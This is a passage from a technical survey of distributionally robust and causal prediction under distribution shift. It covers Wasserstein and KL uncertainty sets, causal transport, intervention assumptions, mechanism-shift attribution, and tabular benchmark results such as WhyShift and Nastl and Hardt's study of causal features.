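A Wasserstein ball around a sample has to be large enough to contain the true distribution, and with many variables the required radius shrinks very slowly as the sample grows. For order 1 and ten variables, halving the radius takes about 1,000 times as much data. If the structural equations are known and the noises are independent and one-dimensional, Ehyaei and colleagues need only four times as much, because they estimate ten separate noise distributions instead of one joint distribution. For estimated equations, they prove that a relaxed version of the distance converges to the right value as the estimates approach the true equations, but they give no rate.

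To compare the sizes of the sets, Ehyaei and colleagues drew 10,000 distributions from each in a model where age affects education, and evaluated five simple functions of the two variables. The largest average found in the graph-based set exceeded the largest in the structural set by 0.7 to 29.6 per cent, depending on the function and the radius. These percentages are approximate because random draws can miss the true worst case. They have not yet proved a duality theorem for the set, which they consider essential for converting the minimax problem into one that is easier to compute.

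Duality is available if the structural equations enter the transport cost and the transport plan is unconstrained. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models*, take this approach to treat similar people alike. They measure the distance between two people by their noise terms, assign zero cost to changes in a sensitive attribute such as gender, and hold the label fixed. In one example, income rises by 2 for each unit of education. A change of 0.05 in a person's educational talent changes education by 0.05 and income by 0.1, but the two versions of the person should still count as similar.

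For linear equations and squared loss with no sensitive attributes, the root of the worst-case loss is again the root of the training loss plus a penalty. The penalty applies to each noise term's total effect on the prediction instead of to the raw coefficients. In the running example it is $r\sqrt{(a+b)^2 + b^2}$, because a change in the risk factor carries over to the laboratory reading. The zero predictor becomes optimal at a radius of 1, compared with 1.58 for the ordinary ball. The transport cost accounts for how a change spreads through the features, but the label stays fixed, so every such change makes the features misleading. On census and criminal justice data, the method treated similar people differently less often than ERM but was slightly less accurate. These tests measured fairness without shifting the data.

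### Causal transport as an order of information

In papers on decision-making, "causal transport" usually has a different meaning. It is a condition on what information the transport plan may use, and it doesn't require a causal graph. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization with Causal and Continuous Structure*, apply it to decisions that depend on observed features. If $(\hat X, \hat Y)$ is a recorded example and $(X, Y)$ is the example after transport, the condition is

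$$X \perp \hat Y \mid \hat X.$$

The causal transport distance is the smallest transport cost among plans under which the new features are independent of the recorded outcome, given the recorded features.

One of Zhang and Wang's applications is a newsvendor who sees the weather before ordering stock. Suppose the records contain two rainy days, one with demand for 10 papers and one with demand for 100. An ordinary transport plan could relabel only the busy day as sunny, creating a link between weather and demand that makes the ordering rule fail. A causal plan must apply the same rule, which may be random, to the weather on both days because the recorded weather is the same. The plan can still change the demand on either day afterwards.

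This condition does not imply that weather causes demand or that a mechanism stays the same. It would apply equally to a laboratory reading and the disease that causes it. Zhang and Wang add an entropy term to the distance because the worst-case distribution in a transport ball typically consists of isolated points, while real demand is usually continuous. They prove a duality theorem for the combined set and fit decision rules made of smoothed regression trees.

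In the running example, the condition prevents the opponent from using a patient's disease status to move the features. If only the features can move and the radius is 2, the worst-case loss of least squares falls from 4.5 to 2.5. The worst plan adds $\sqrt2$ to each feature of every patient, as a miscalibrated instrument could. The zero predictor has a worst-case loss of 2 and remains optimal, because shifting $X_1$ still has the same transport cost as shifting $X_2$.

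## Do fixed-form interventions on a fixed graph match real environments?

An intervention set protects a predictor only if the real test distributions belong to it. Wildberger, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *On the Interventional Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, give the standard account of how environments arise. For each environment, nature picks some variables and replaces their mechanisms, while the causal graph and all other mechanisms stay the same. They acknowledge that assumptions about the type of intervention are often unverifiable. For prediction, the account amounts to five claims:

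1. All environments have the same variables, with the same meaning.
2. All environments have the same causal graph.
3. The mechanism of $Y$ does not change.
4. The changes have the stated form, such as an added term that is independent of the noise.
5. Test environments change only in directions in which the training environments also differ.

The uncertainty sets depend on these claims to different degrees.

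| Claim | Arbitrary interventions on the features | Anchor regression and DRIG | KL ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same variables | needed | needed | needed |
| Same graph | only for the causes of $Y$ | needed | not needed |
| Same mechanism for $Y$ | needed | needed, apart from shifts like those in training | not needed |
| Stated form | not needed | needed | not needed |
| Directions seen in training | not needed if the causes are known | needed | not needed |

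A KL ball instead requires the test distribution to lie within its radius.

A designed gene perturbation nearly satisfies the claims. In the yeast experiments, the laboratory deletes one gene and measures the same genes in every culture. The mechanism of the predicted gene stays intact if the deletion acts only on its intended target. Nanavati, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth (2026), in *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts*, note that biological interventions usually target one feature at a time. But a deletion fixes the gene's activity at zero, so it does not have the additive form. The yeast data therefore fit the set of arbitrary interventions better than the sets used by anchor regression and DRIG.

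### Variables that change meaning

The claim about variables is plausible when one organisation collects all the data in the same way. *Why did the distribution change?* (Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues, 2021) compares the incomes of men and women in US census records from 1994. The census codes education, occupation and income the same way for both groups, so any difference between the two distributions comes from the population rather than the questionnaire.

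Medical records are less stable. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, point out that COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, so hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. A model trained to predict the pneumonia code would therefore have a different target after April, even if the patients and the disease were the same. The definition of sepsis also changed, from one based on signs of inflammation to one based on organ dysfunction. Features can change meaning too, as when a model trained on body mass index measured in a clinic later receives figures that patients report themselves.

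One could describe a new way of coding labels as a change in the mechanism that generates the recorded label. The claim about the variables then holds, but the claim about the mechanism of $Y$ fails, so the causal predictor is no better protected.

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) lists two kinds of shift that interventions do not naturally represent: selection bias and changes in the set of variables.

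### Selection and feedback

A policy can change the data without changing the causal graph. Butler and colleagues give the example of lung cancer screening, which now covers people aged 55 to 74 who have ever smoked. With wider criteria, doctors would find some tumours earlier, when patients have lost less weight. In their graph, the screening policy has a single arrow, to weight loss, and all the other arrows stay the same.

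Selection into the sample is harder to accommodate. The graph needs an extra node for whether a patient enters the data, and the recorded distribution is conditional on that node. Suppose the hospital in the running example admits only patients whose laboratory reading $X_2$ is at least one standard deviation above the mean, the top 16 per cent. The equations for $X_1$, $Y$ and $X_2$ are the same as in training. Among the admitted patients, however, $Y$ exceeds $X_1$ by 0.88 on average, because a high reading is more likely when $N_Y$ is large. The causal predictor's loss rises from 1 to 1.51.

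Least squares keeps its loss of 0.5 because its error is independent of both features, so selection by a feature does not affect it. The predictor $\tfrac56X_1 + \tfrac16X_2$ minimises the worst-case loss over shifts of up to 2 in $X_2$, but its loss here is 0.95, above its guaranteed maximum of 0.833. If the hospital instead admits the 16 per cent of patients with the most severe disease, no feature-based rule is safe. Least squares then has a loss of 0.69, and the causal predictor has a loss of 1.76.

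The claim about the graph also fails when there is feedback. If disease leads to treatment and treatment reduces disease, a graph without time needs arrows in both directions, but most of the sets in the earlier sections assume no cycles. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) links structural causal models to the equilibria of processes that unfold over time. It treats the causal model as a compressed description of the process and stresses that real actions take time to produce their effects.

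The delay matters when data come from a process that has not settled. Suppose a patient's reading moves halfway to the current disease level $Y$ between visits, so that it eventually settles at $Y$. A drug that lowers $Y$ by 4 today lowers the reading by only 2 by the next visit. Although the laboratory has not changed, data from that visit look as if its readings were 2 too high.

### A new treatment policy

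The mechanism of $Y$ often stays the same when hospitals change how they take measurements. Butler and colleagues mention imaging equipment that produces different pictures of the same disease. Replacing the scanner changes the features but not what causes the disease. But revised treatment protocols can change how patients' features relate to their outcomes.

In the running example, let a hospital use the causal predictor $X_1$ to plan preventive treatment. Each patient receives a dose $T$ above or below the standard one, and a unit of treatment lowers the disease by one unit:

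$$Y = X_1 - T + N_Y.$$

If the hospital sets $T = X_1$, the treatment cancels the effect of the risk factor and leaves $Y = N_Y$. The hospital can adopt this policy because it has the causal predictor, but the predictor is wrong once the policy is in place.

Whether the mechanism of $Y$ has changed depends on which variables the model includes. If it includes $T$, the equation for $Y$ is the same under both policies, and only the mechanism of $T$ has changed. The causal predictor becomes $X_1 - T$, with a loss of 1 under either policy. But if every patient in the training data received the standard dose, the data contain no information about the effect of $T$, so adding $T$ at test time doesn't help.

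Butler and colleagues also note that the distribution of $Y$ given $X$ may change because of a new causal mechanism, a shift in a hidden common cause, or selection. All three look the same statistically but need different remedies. In one of their fictional examples, a sepsis model fails at a second hospital because the monitoring equipment is different. Reweighting the patients does not improve the model, because the measurements need recalibrating.

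### Four predictors and three changes

A laboratory whose readings are all 2 too high satisfies the claim about form, because its error is a constant added to every reading. A laboratory with faulty equipment may instead report numbers unrelated to the disease. The table compares the four predictors under each change and under the new treatment policy. Least squares is also the solution for the KL ball, and the zero predictor is the solution for the Wasserstein ball of radius 2 in which only the features move.

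| Distribution | $\tfrac12X_1 + \tfrac12X_2$ | 0 | $X_1$ | $\tfrac56X_1 + \tfrac16X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.722 |
| $X_2$ shifted by 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.833 |
| $X_2$ replaced by independent noise of variance 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.111 |
| Effect of $X_1$ on $Y$ removed | 0.75 | 1 | 2 | 1.417 |

The faulty laboratory reports $X_2 = V$, independent noise with mean zero and variance 3. The proof that the causal predictor is optimal used this same distribution, under which the loss is $(1-a)^2 + 1 + 3b^2$. For $\tfrac56X_1 + \tfrac16X_2$, the loss is $\tfrac1{36} + 1 + \tfrac3{36} = 1.111$, above the 0.833 guaranteed for the bounded set.

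The guarantee fails because the change does not have the stated form. We can always write the new reading as the old one plus a term, $V = Y + N_2 + d$, but $d = V - Y - N_2$ then depends on $Y$ and $N_2$. The mean square of $d$ is 6, which also exceeds the limit of 4. An independent shift with the same mean square would give a loss of 0.889, so most of the increase comes from the dependence.

A smaller fault shows even more clearly that the form of a change matters apart from its size. If the new reading is $X_2 = N_2$, the added term is $-Y$, with a mean square of 2. This is half the limit, yet the loss is 1.056. Budhathoki and colleagues give a nonlinear case, where $X_2 = 2X_1 + N_2$ becomes $X_2 = X_1^3 + N_2$. The graph is the same, but the added term depends on $X_1$, the direct cause of $X_2$, so no independent shift reproduces the change.

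Removing the effect of $X_1$ on $Y$ gives $Y = N_Y$ and $X_2 = N_Y + N_2$. The error is $-aN_1 + (1-b)N_Y - bN_2$, and the loss is

$$a^2 + (1-b)^2 + b^2.$$

The causal predictor has a loss of 2, which is worse than always predicting zero, because it predicts the disease from a variable that is no longer related to it. The predictor $\tfrac56X_1 + \tfrac16X_2$ has most of the same problem. Least squares does best of the four because the laboratory reading still reflects the disease. Predicting from the reading alone, with a weight of one half, would give a loss of 0.5.

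The KL divergences from training are 2 for the shifted reading, 1.45 for the faulty laboratory and 0.5 for the removed effect. All three distributions therefore lie in the KL ball of radius 2, and its bound of 3.47 on the loss of least squares holds in every row.

The predictor $\tfrac56X_1 + \tfrac16X_2$ has the smallest maximum loss in the table, 1.417, compared with 2 for each of the other three. A compromise can perform reasonably well even where its guarantee no longer applies. But this ranking depends on which rows the table includes, and a large enough shift in $X_2$ would favour the causal predictor.

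The claim about directions holds if the training laboratories report a measurement 1 too high or 1 too low and a future laboratory is off by 2 on the same measurement. It fails if the training hospitals differ only in $X_1$, as in the earlier discussion of anchor regression.

### Can interventions represent any change?

One possible defense of the causal account is that interventions can be more flexible than additive shifts. In *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026) consider interventions that remap each value $i$ of a finite-valued variable to value $j$ with probability $p_{ij}$. They state that such interventions can turn any conditional distribution into any other.

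For fixed values of the direct causes, remapping can produce any target distribution by drawing the new value from that distribution, whatever the old value was. Remapping can reach an arbitrary conditional distribution only if its probabilities can depend on the direct causes. A single set of probabilities for all patients is not enough, because remapping a test result unrelated to the disease cannot make it informative.

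Richens and Everitt extend the argument to joint distributions. If we draw a patient at random from any target distribution and fix every variable at that patient's values, the resulting mixture of interventions reproduces the target exactly. Reweighting is almost as flexible. Thams, Saengkyongam and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Testing under Distributional Shifts*, note that it can turn any training distribution with positive density everywhere into any target distribution.

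The same construction reproduces the data of a hospital that admits only patients with high readings. But it intervenes on all three variables, including $Y$, so it gives no reason to expect that the hospital shares any mechanism with the other hospitals. Selection bias can therefore be on Richens and Everitt's list even though mixtures of interventions can produce every distribution over the recorded variables.

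The problem with the defence is that a set containing all these interventions contains every distribution, so it cannot rank predictors, and calling a new hospital an intervention does not rule out any distribution. The bound of 0.833 exists because the set excludes the reading $X_2 = N_2$, and the causal predictor is optimal over arbitrary interventions on the features because that set excludes new treatment policies. Guarantees depend on what a set excludes, so the exclusions need evidence. Thams and colleagues report that when the assumed shift is wrong, the guarantee for their statistical tests still holds, but for a distribution other than the one of interest.

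We can also know that a change is an intervention without knowing which one it is. Ceriscioli and Mohan give the example of a fair coin that now lands heads 75 per cent of the time. Someone may be turning half of the tails into heads, or turning all tails into heads and half of the original heads into tails. Applied to a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time, the first intervention gives 95 per cent heads and the second gives 55 per cent. Two explanations that fit the observed change equally well can therefore lead to very different predictions for the next environment.

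Flexible interventions are more useful when a system can adapt after the change. Ceriscioli and Mohan study an agent that assigns probabilities to the possible interventions and updates them as observations arrive. They prove that its planning problem keeps the mathematical structure on which standard algorithms rely. Richens and Everitt consider an agent that knows which intervention has occurred. If it makes near-optimal decisions under every mixture of a broad class of interventions, one can reconstruct an approximate causal model from its decisions. This result requires mild conditions and assumes that the decisions do not affect the environment. A robust predictor is fixed before the change, so it can neither learn from later observations nor use knowledge of which intervention occurred.

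### The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis

We could limit how many mechanisms change at once, as a middle ground between allowing every change and fixing the form of each one. Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022), in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, study the idea that real distribution shifts come from a small number of changed mechanisms. Their formal assumption is weaker, requiring only that each environment changes at least one mechanism and leaves at least one alone. They also assume that all environments share a graph, that an intervention does not change a variable's direct causes, and that a change in one mechanism carries no information about changes in the others.

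Sparsity helps find the direction of causation. If $X_1$ causes $X_2$ and only one of the two mechanisms changes, then both the distribution of $X_2$ and that of $X_1$ given $X_2$ change, apart from accidental cancellations. More conditional distributions therefore change under a wrong graph than under the true one. Perry and colleagues define the Mechanism Shift Score of a graph as the number of conditional distributions that change, summed over all pairs of environments, and choose the graph with the lowest score.

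In the running example, the graphs $X_1 \to Y \to X_2$, $X_1 \leftarrow Y \to X_2$ and $X_1 \leftarrow Y \leftarrow X_2$ imply the same conditional independences, so a single training distribution cannot distinguish them. Suppose one hospital has no shift, one shifts $X_2$ by 2, and one shifts $X_1$ by 1. Over the three pairs of hospitals, the true graph, $X_1 \to Y \to X_2$, has a score of 4, the graph in which $Y$ causes both features has 6, and the reversed chain has 8.

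Comparing environments in pairs is important because changes that are sparse between any two environments may be dense across all of them. If a different mechanism changes in each of 20 hospitals, pooling the data makes all 20 mechanisms appear unstable. Perry and colleagues prove that, with enough sparsely changing environments, the true graph alone has the lowest score with high probability.

Sparsity alone does not yield a useful uncertainty set. If one of the three mechanisms in the running example may shift by any amount, but we don't know which, every linear predictor has infinite robust risk, because large shifts in $X_2$ rule out any predictor with $b \ne 0$ and large shifts in $Y$ rule out any predictor with $b \ne 1$. If the shift is at most 2, least squares is optimal, with a robust risk of 1.5. If all three mechanisms may shift by up to 2 at once, least squares is still optimal,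 but its robust risk is 4.5. Sparsity therefore lowers the worst-case loss by two thirds without changing the predictor. To favour $X_1$ over $X_2$, we have to know which mechanism is unstable.

Real changes may also not be sparse. Perry and colleagues assume sparse changes because mechanisms are independent, so changing one need not change another. But one cause outside the model can change several mechanisms at once. Butler and colleagues say that changes usually occur together in healthcare, where a new hospital can bring different patients, equipment and protocols. Budhathoki and colleagues say that some mechanisms are always changing in large systems such as supply chains, where teams keep updating their forecasting and purchasing software. The next section uses benchmark studies to examine how often the distribution of $Y$ given $X$ changes in practice.

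### Finding the mechanisms that changed

Invariant causal prediction tests only regressions of $Y$. If the graph is known, we can test every mechanism separately. Budhathoki and colleagues combine the samples from two environments, add a label $A$ that is 1 for one and $-1$ for the other, and test for each variable whether

$$X_j \perp A \mid \text{direct causes of } X_j.$$

If the test finds dependence, they treat the mechanism of $X_j$ as changed. They use a kernel test, which can detect nonlinear differences, because the form of the change is unknown.

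A large system may have many changed mechanisms, and some matter more than others. The KL divergence between the new and old joint distributions is a sum with one term for each mechanism,

$$D(\tilde P \,\|\, P) = \sum_j D\big(\tilde P(X_j \mid \text{direct causes}) \,\|\, P(X_j \mid \text{direct causes})\big),$$

where each term is an average over the direct causes in the new environment. When the laboratory shifts $X_2$ by 2, the terms for $X_1$ and $Y$ are zero and the term for $X_2$ is 2, the whole divergence.

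A change in the mean of one variable is harder to divide among its causes. Suppose the mean of $X_1$ rises from 0 to 2 and its effect on $Y$ doubles from 1 to 2, so that the mean of $Y$ rises from 0 to 4. If we replace the distribution of $X_1$ first, each change adds 2. If we replace the mechanism of $Y$ first, that change adds nothing, because $X_1$ still has mean 0, and the rise in $X_1$ then adds all 4. Budhathoki and colleagues use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each change's contribution over all possible orders. It attributes 3 to $X_1$ and 1 to the mechanism of $Y$.

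*ShapShift* (2026) applies the same averaging to the subgroups in a decision tree to explain why a model's average prediction has changed. It replaces the subgroups' probabilities one at a time, which has the form of an intervention on a graph of probabilities. But the graph describes the tree, so the result does not identify which physical mechanism changed.

Budhathoki and colleagues applied their method to the census data, with a graph in which education affects occupation and both affect income. Nearly all of the difference in average income between men and women came from the distribution of occupation given education. The distribution of education and the distribution of income given education and occupation contributed almost nothing. Budhathoki and colleagues suggest that men and women with the same level of education have often studied different subjects. If so, the apparent difference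 in the mechanism for occupation may partly be a difference in subject studied, which the graph leaves out.

The results also depend on the model that estimates each mechanism. In simulations with linear equations and two to five variables, linear regression recovered the true contributions almost exactly from 1,000 observations. Gradient-boosted trees did worse, and their error grew with the size of the shift.

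Wildberger and colleagues use the KL sum to check an estimated causal model. They leave out the terms for mechanisms known to have changed, and the remaining terms add up to zero if the model is right. For the reversed chain $X_2 \to Y \to X_1$, the shift of 2 in the laboratory reading divides into 0.67 for $X_2$ and 1.33 for $Y$ given $X_2$. Someone who knows that only the laboratory changed can conclude from the remaining 1.33 that the graph is wrong. Without that knowledge, they might attribute most of the change to the disease.

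### What the tests cannot detect

A test can miss a real change when samples are small. With 100 patients from each of two hospitals, a test at the 5 per cent level that compares the mean of $Y - X_1$ detects a difference of 0.4 about four times in five, but a difference of 0.2 less than one time in three. Passing such a test is therefore weak evidence that a mechanism is the same. Testing 20 stable mechanisms at this level also produces one false alarm on average.

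Tests based on recorded variables also cannot distinguish a changed mechanism from a changed hidden cause. Nanavati et al. consider the equation $X = \alpha Z + \gamma W + \varepsilon$, where $Z$ is unrecorded. If the mean of $Z$ rises by $\delta$, the average of $X$ at a given $W$ rises by $\alpha\delta$, so the mechanism of $X$ appears to have changed even though its equation is the same. Wildberger et al. and Perry et al. avoid part of this problem by assuming that hidden common causes are constant within each environment, which is another assumption about unmeasured variables.

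Comparing several environments can provide some evidence of hidden causes. Nanavati and colleagues look for variables whose observed mechanisms change in the same environments. A change in a hidden common cause affects the mechanisms of the variables it directly causes, while a change in a selection rule affects every recorded variable that influences selection, directly or indirectly. Their algorithm, STRUBI, groups variables that change together, then calculates what share of the variables in the group and their causes belong to the group. If the share is at least 0.6, it classifies the group as affected by selection, and otherwise by hidden confounding. They report that it distinguished the two correctly on cell-signalling data. The theory assumes that changes are sparse and independent and that a single hidden variable is responsible for each group.

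The form of a change is partly testable. If the laboratory adds an independent shift, then $X_2 - Y$ is independent of $Y$ in the new environment. For the faulty laboratory, $X_2 - Y$ is strongly correlated with $Y$, so a regression would detect the problem. This check requires the right graph and patients from the new environment whose outcomes are known. Like the invariance tests, it covers only changes that have already occurred.

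Without outcomes from the new environment, even a large change in the features may not show which predictor to use. When a new treatment policy removes the effect of $X_1$ on $Y$, the features become independent, with variances 1 and 2. A faulty laboratory that reports pure noise of variance 2 for $X_2$ produces the same feature distribution. The best predictor is $\tfrac12X_2$ under the new policy but $X_1$ with the faulty laboratory.

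## What real data show about shifts and robust methods

Under covariate shift, an accurate ERM model remains a good choice. If the distribution of $Y$ given $X$ changes, the choice of uncertainty set and the reason for the change both matter more. Several benchmarks now show how often each kind of shift occurs and whether robust methods help.

### Which shifts occur in tabular data

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces WhyShift, a benchmark built from five data sets on people, taxi rides and road accidents. Three come from the American Community Survey, run by the US Census Bureau, and are used to predict whether a person earns at least 50,000 dollars, has recently moved house, or has public health insurance. For each source-target pair, the researchers train a model on data from one place or year and test it on data from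 another.

They divide a fall in accuracy between the two kinds of change using a method by Tiffany Cai and colleagues. The method constructs a shared distribution of the features, concentrated on values that are common in both places. The part of the fall due to $Y$ given $X$ is the increase in the model's loss on this shared distribution when the outcomes come from the target instead of the source. The rest is due to $X$.

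In 87.2 per cent of 169 source-target pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points, changes in $Y$ given $X$ explained over half of the fall (the figure in the paper's introduction is 80 per cent). The table lists the seven pairs that Liu and colleagues study in detail. Its last column shows how well a straight line predicts target accuracy from source accuracy across all the models they trained.

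| Task and shift | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to $Y$ given $X$ | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi ride length, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accident severity, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
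| Public insurance, New York 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues created the last shift artificially, by sampling different age groups. Of the six natural shifts, only the one over time is mainly a change in $X$. $R^2$ is low for the other five, so the best model in the source is often not the best in the target, and validation on source data is a poor way to choose a model for the target.

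The 87.2 per cent figure covers only pairs with a large fall in accuracy, so it doesn't measure how common these changes are in general. The data also come only from economics and transport. Liu and colleagues expect fewer such changes in images, because a picture usually contains most of the information needed to label it.

$Y$ given $X$ can also change without a change in the mechanism of $Y$. In the running example, the loss of least squares rises to 1.5 at every value of the features if the laboratory's readings shift by 2, and also if an unrecorded cause raises the disease itself by 2. The method therefore attributes either increase entirely to $Y$ given $X$. But the causal predictor's loss is 1 after the laboratory's shift and 5 after the rise in disease, so we can't tell from WhyShift's main finding whether a causal predictor would have helped.

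Liu and colleagues suspect that missing features cause most of the changes they found, and one case supports this. When they compared people with the same recorded features in California and Puerto Rico, income differed most among college graduates in jobs such as management, business and education. They guessed that knowledge of English mattered and added it from the original survey, which reduced the drop in accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1. Adding the same feature made no significant difference for a model moved from California to South Dakota, so it helps to know the target before deciding what to measure.

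### Ball methods on these data

WhyShift compares 22 methods, including DRO with the CVaR set, DRO with the chi-square ball, and group DRO. It tests 200 configurations of each method on every source-target pair. The distributionally robust methods were competitive in three of the seven settings and did worse in the other four. Their accuracy also varied greatly with the configuration.

This comparison is weaker evidence about the sets than it seems, because the model class differs too. Liu and colleagues trained the distributionally robust methods as neural networks, while some competing methods used XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees and usually does very well on tabular data. Tree ensembles had competitive target accuracy in six of the seven settings, but they lost about as much accuracy between source and target as other models did, so their advantage may come from a better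 fit to the source.

Tuning also matters. For the shift from California to Puerto Rico, Liu and colleagues also chose each method's configuration using labelled target data. This improved the robust methods considerably, but also improved tree ensembles. Singh and colleagues likewise used labelled target data to tune every method in their experiments with RISe.

The same four researchers later expanded the study to eight data sets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. In the August 2025 revision, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), they report that robust methods performed no better than ordinary ones, and that the model class and hyperparameters had a bigger effect than the uncertainty set or its radius. A fair test of uncertainty sets has to hold the model class fixed. The software library *DRO* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes this easier by implementing 14 distributionally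 robust formulations and 9 model classes, in 79 combinations.

The newest figures come from *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026). Its baselines include models trained on data from Arizona, Massachusetts or Michigan and tested on data from the same state or one of the other two. The table gives overall and worst-subpopulation accuracy in per cent, averaged over the states.

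| Method | Same state, overall | Same state, worst | New state, overall | New state, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, neural network | 77.90 | 63.74 | 77.17 | 62.63 |
| XGBoost | 79.13 | 66.05 | 78.15 | 64.33 |
| CVaR set | 76.11 | 66.38 | 73.57 | 60.89 |
| Chi-square ball | 75.88 | 64.97 | 73.36 | 60.92 |
| KL ball | 76.67 | 65.03 | 74.76 | 61.23 |

Within a state, the CVaR set has the effect expected from the theory. Compared with the ERM network, it lowers overall accuracy by 1.8 points and raises accuracy in the worst subpopulation by 2.6 points. XGBoost achieves almost the same worst-case accuracy without an uncertainty set, and its overall accuracy is 3 points higher than with the CVaR set.

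In a new state, all three robust methods are less accurate than the ERM network, both overall and on the worst subpopulation. The gap on the worst subpopulation is at most 1.7 points, which is smaller than the reported variation in the ERM figure, but the overall gap of 2.4 to 3.8 points is much larger than that variation. These uncertainty sets protect against poor performance on subpopulations of the training state. If people with the same features have different outcomes elsewhere, the new state may contain no group that matches a subpopulation in the set, and the robust methods then give up accuracy in training without any benefit in the new state.

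### Do causal features carry over better?

If distance from the training distribution describes real shifts poorly, causal structure might describe them better. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tests this on 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Fourteen of the tasks come from *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023).

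Nobody knows the true causal graph for such data, so Nastl and Hardt sorted the features by hand, using published research, information from government institutions and advice from a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. Arguably causal features are the causal ones plus any others that plausibly affect the target, even if the target may also affect them. Anti-causal features are effects of the target.

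The causal features for diabetes diagnosis include education, former smoking and sex. Obesity and diet are only arguably causal, because people change their habits after a diagnosis and insulin treatment can lead to weight gain. High blood pressure and heart disease are anti-causal. The environments in this task are racial groups.

Nastl and Hardt then trained many kinds of model on each set of features, from boosted trees to neural networks. They tried 50 configurations of each, chose among them by accuracy on validation data from the training environments, and tested them in new ones. The results go against causal features on almost every measure:

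- Models with all features had the highest accuracy in new environments in all 16 tasks, up to error bars. Arguably causal features came next and causal features last.
- The fall in accuracy between environments was significantly smaller with all features than with causal features in 7 tasks. Causal features had a smaller fall in only one task, hospital mortality, where the model simply predicted the majority label.
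- Adding anti-causal features to the causal or arguably causal ones improved accuracy in new environments in all five tasks that had any, although models with only anti-causal features did extremely badly in two of them.

Eight tasks had enough training environments to test five related methods that try to find stable relations automatically, including REx and invariant risk minimisation (IRM, the method of Arjovsky and colleagues). None of the five beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction identified a cause in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt applied it. Another algorithm, which infers a graph from conditional independences, listed the number of weeks worked last year as a cause of unemployment, although the number of weeks worked is more plausibly a result.

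The hand-made classification surely contains errors, as Nastl and Hardt acknowledge. To check whether these errors matter, they removed each causal feature in turn, added single features to the arguably causal ones, and tested 500 random subsets of features for each task. No reduced set did better than all features, except for a few in the task of predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly. In that task, accuracy in new environments rose when they removed the feature for the skill that the question tests. This skill is almost certainly a cause of the answer, so this exception isn't evidence in favour of causal predictors.

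These checks can't show what a model with all the true causes would have achieved. For two hospital tasks, the data contain 7,491 features, of which Nastl and Hardt classified 1,445 as arguably causal and only 5 as causal. In 7 of the 16 tasks, models with causal features did little more than predict the majority label. The experiment is a good test of selecting features by causal knowledge, as a practitioner could, but a weak test of the theorem about the causal predictor, which assumes all the causes are available.

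### Mild shifts, missing causes and unstable mechanisms

One possible explanation is that the shifts were mild, since least squares beats the causal predictor when the laboratory reading shifts only a little. Nastl and Hardt also found in simulations that causal features give the best accuracy only after a strong shift. But mild shifts can't explain why accuracy often fell more with causal features, because in the running example the causal predictor's loss doesn't rise at all when $X_2$ shifts.

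In classification, a fall in accuracy with causal features does not prove that the mechanism of $Y$ changed. For example, a model that always predicts the majority label becomes less accurate whenever that label becomes less common, which can happen while the mechanism stays the same.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, examined the three data sets where models trained on causal features did worst relative to models trained on all features. Many of the features that Nastl and Hardt had classified as causal were among those whose relation to the target changed most. That relation changed greatly for place of birth and race in the income data, and for age and difficulty with vision in the insurance data. For many non-causal features, it changed little or not at all. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the classification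 is wrong or unmeasured variables influence both the features and the target.

A third possibility is that the other causes changed. Causal theory implies that the distribution of $Y$ is stable only given all its causes together. A causal relation can also differ between places. Nastl and Hardt mention studies in which smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less in California.

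Machlanski and colleagues also simulate a case where the causal feature does better in a new environment. The target is $y = ax + s\,b^\top r$ plus noise, with $s = 1$ in training and $s = -1$ in the test. They call $x$ causal and $r$ non-causal. But as written, $r$ appears in the equation for $y$, so reversing the sign of $s$ changes the target's own mechanism. The simulation shows that dropping a feature helps when its relation to the target reverses, but not that causal features are the stable ones.

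Missing causes can explain both of Nastl and Hardt's main results. Suppose that in the running example $N_Y$ is diet, which nobody recorded, and that the data contain a grocery bill $V = N_Y + N_V$ with standard normal noise $N_V$. The bill doesn't cause the disease, but the predictor $X_1 + \tfrac12V$ has a training loss of 0.5, compared with 1 for the causal predictor. If a change in diet raises the mean of $N_Y$ by 2, the loss rises to 1.5 for the predictor that uses the bill and to 5 for the causal predictor. The non-causal feature improves accuracy on both the training data and the shifted data. It also makes the loss increase less under the shift, because it partly reflects the change in diet.

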